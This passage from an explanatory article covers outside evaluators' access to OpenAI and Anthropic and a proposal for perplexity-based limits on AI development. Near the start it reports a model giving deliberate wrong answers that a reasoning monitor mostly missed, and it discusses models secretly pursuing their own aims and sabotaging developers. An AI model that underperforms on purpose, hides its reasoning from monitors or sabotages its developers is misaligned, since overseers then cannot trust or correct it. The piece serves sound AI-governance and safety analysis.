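- If a model reasoned its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

A single clear counterexample could disprove the second or third claim. The third is easier to check because it covers a finite record of past events, though the record may be too large to read. The second depends on which tests count as strong. The fourth is about hypothetical cases, so assessors could test it by having models produce examples of subversive reasoning and seeing how many the monitors catch. OpenAI's monitor missed most of Astra's deliberate wrong answers when the model was told to hide them.

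Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model will not be enough to assess whether it is secretly pursuing its own aims. Apollo wants outsiders to study earlier versions of the model, the rewards it received in training and how the developer responded to warning signs. Someone who finds that training rewarded subversion can show others the evidence. Finding no such reward is much weaker evidence that the model has no secret aims, because a model may learn something its trainers never intended.

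The agreement limits what Apollo can show others. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

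### Evaluators inside the companies

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had such access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of architectural details because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when there is enough reason. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

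Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. He argues that six people will spend most of their time just keeping up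 with the documents. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators, which a bank can't do with its regulator.

METR doesn't accept payment for its work, which should help it stay independent. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. An evaluator that depends on a company for access may still worry about whether it will get access again.

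In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including Apollo. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the model learns by trial and error. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

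Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before any substantive conversation with others. Von Arx says that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An employee who has noticed a problem nobody is looking for may be the person an evaluator most needs to meet, but OpenAI may not have thought to approve that person.

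OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It plans a second project with Transluce in early 2027 that will include information on how test results affect release decisions. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects currently checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He is glad the projects are happening, but says they fall well short of Altman's promise.

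These limits matter more when the evidence is ambiguous. If an evaluator finds a log of a model sabotaging its developers' work, the log demonstrates the sabotage to everyone allowed to see it. With ambiguous evidence, evaluators may be better informed but still disagree, as METR's staff did after eleven weeks with Anthropic's data. Outsiders then have to trust the evaluators, and the redactions make it hard to know how much to trust them.

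### A common limit

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers agree not to pass certain limits until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For each token, a tester takes the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the log-perplexity is

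−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 and then 0.125 would score (0.69 + 2.08) / 2 = 1.39, the same as if it had given 0.25 both times. Lower scores are better. On OpenAI's main test set, drawn from its internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 40%. A more recent model scored about 0.76, or 47%, and began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

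Such a limit is attractive because anyone with the model and the test set can check whether a company has passed it. Pachocki wants each limit to come with a concrete condition for going further, such as a successor to the monitors that read models' reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he did not set a first limit or a date.

Pachocki himself objects that companies' scores are hard to compare because they use different test sets and training data. Microsoft was able to report a comparable score of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol, only because OpenAI let it use the same test set and both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. He also objects that perplexity has an unknown minimum, because no model can predict text perfectly, so equal drops in score could reflect very different gains in ability. If the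 minimum were 0.60, going from 1.00 to 0.95 would remove an eighth of the avoidable error, while going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of it.

A more serious problem is that perplexity doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed the far more capable GPT-5.2. It would also have encouraged companies to put more effort into training it didn't cover. Pachocki says the limits should use other measurements too, and a limit that combined perplexity with tests of the finished model would be harder to get around.

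Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed OpenAI's figures and called perplexity a natural measure for limits. Another METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, wasn't sure perplexity was exactly right but thought it much better than limiting computing power alone, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computers. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too, even if nobody can yet compare scores between companies, because changes within one family of models would still be informative.

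Developers would still have to decide where to put the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores. Two companies could both measure 0.71 and still disagree about whether 0.70 was dangerous. Companies that accepted a common limit would at least have to argue about it before training the model, when none of them yet had a finished product to sell.
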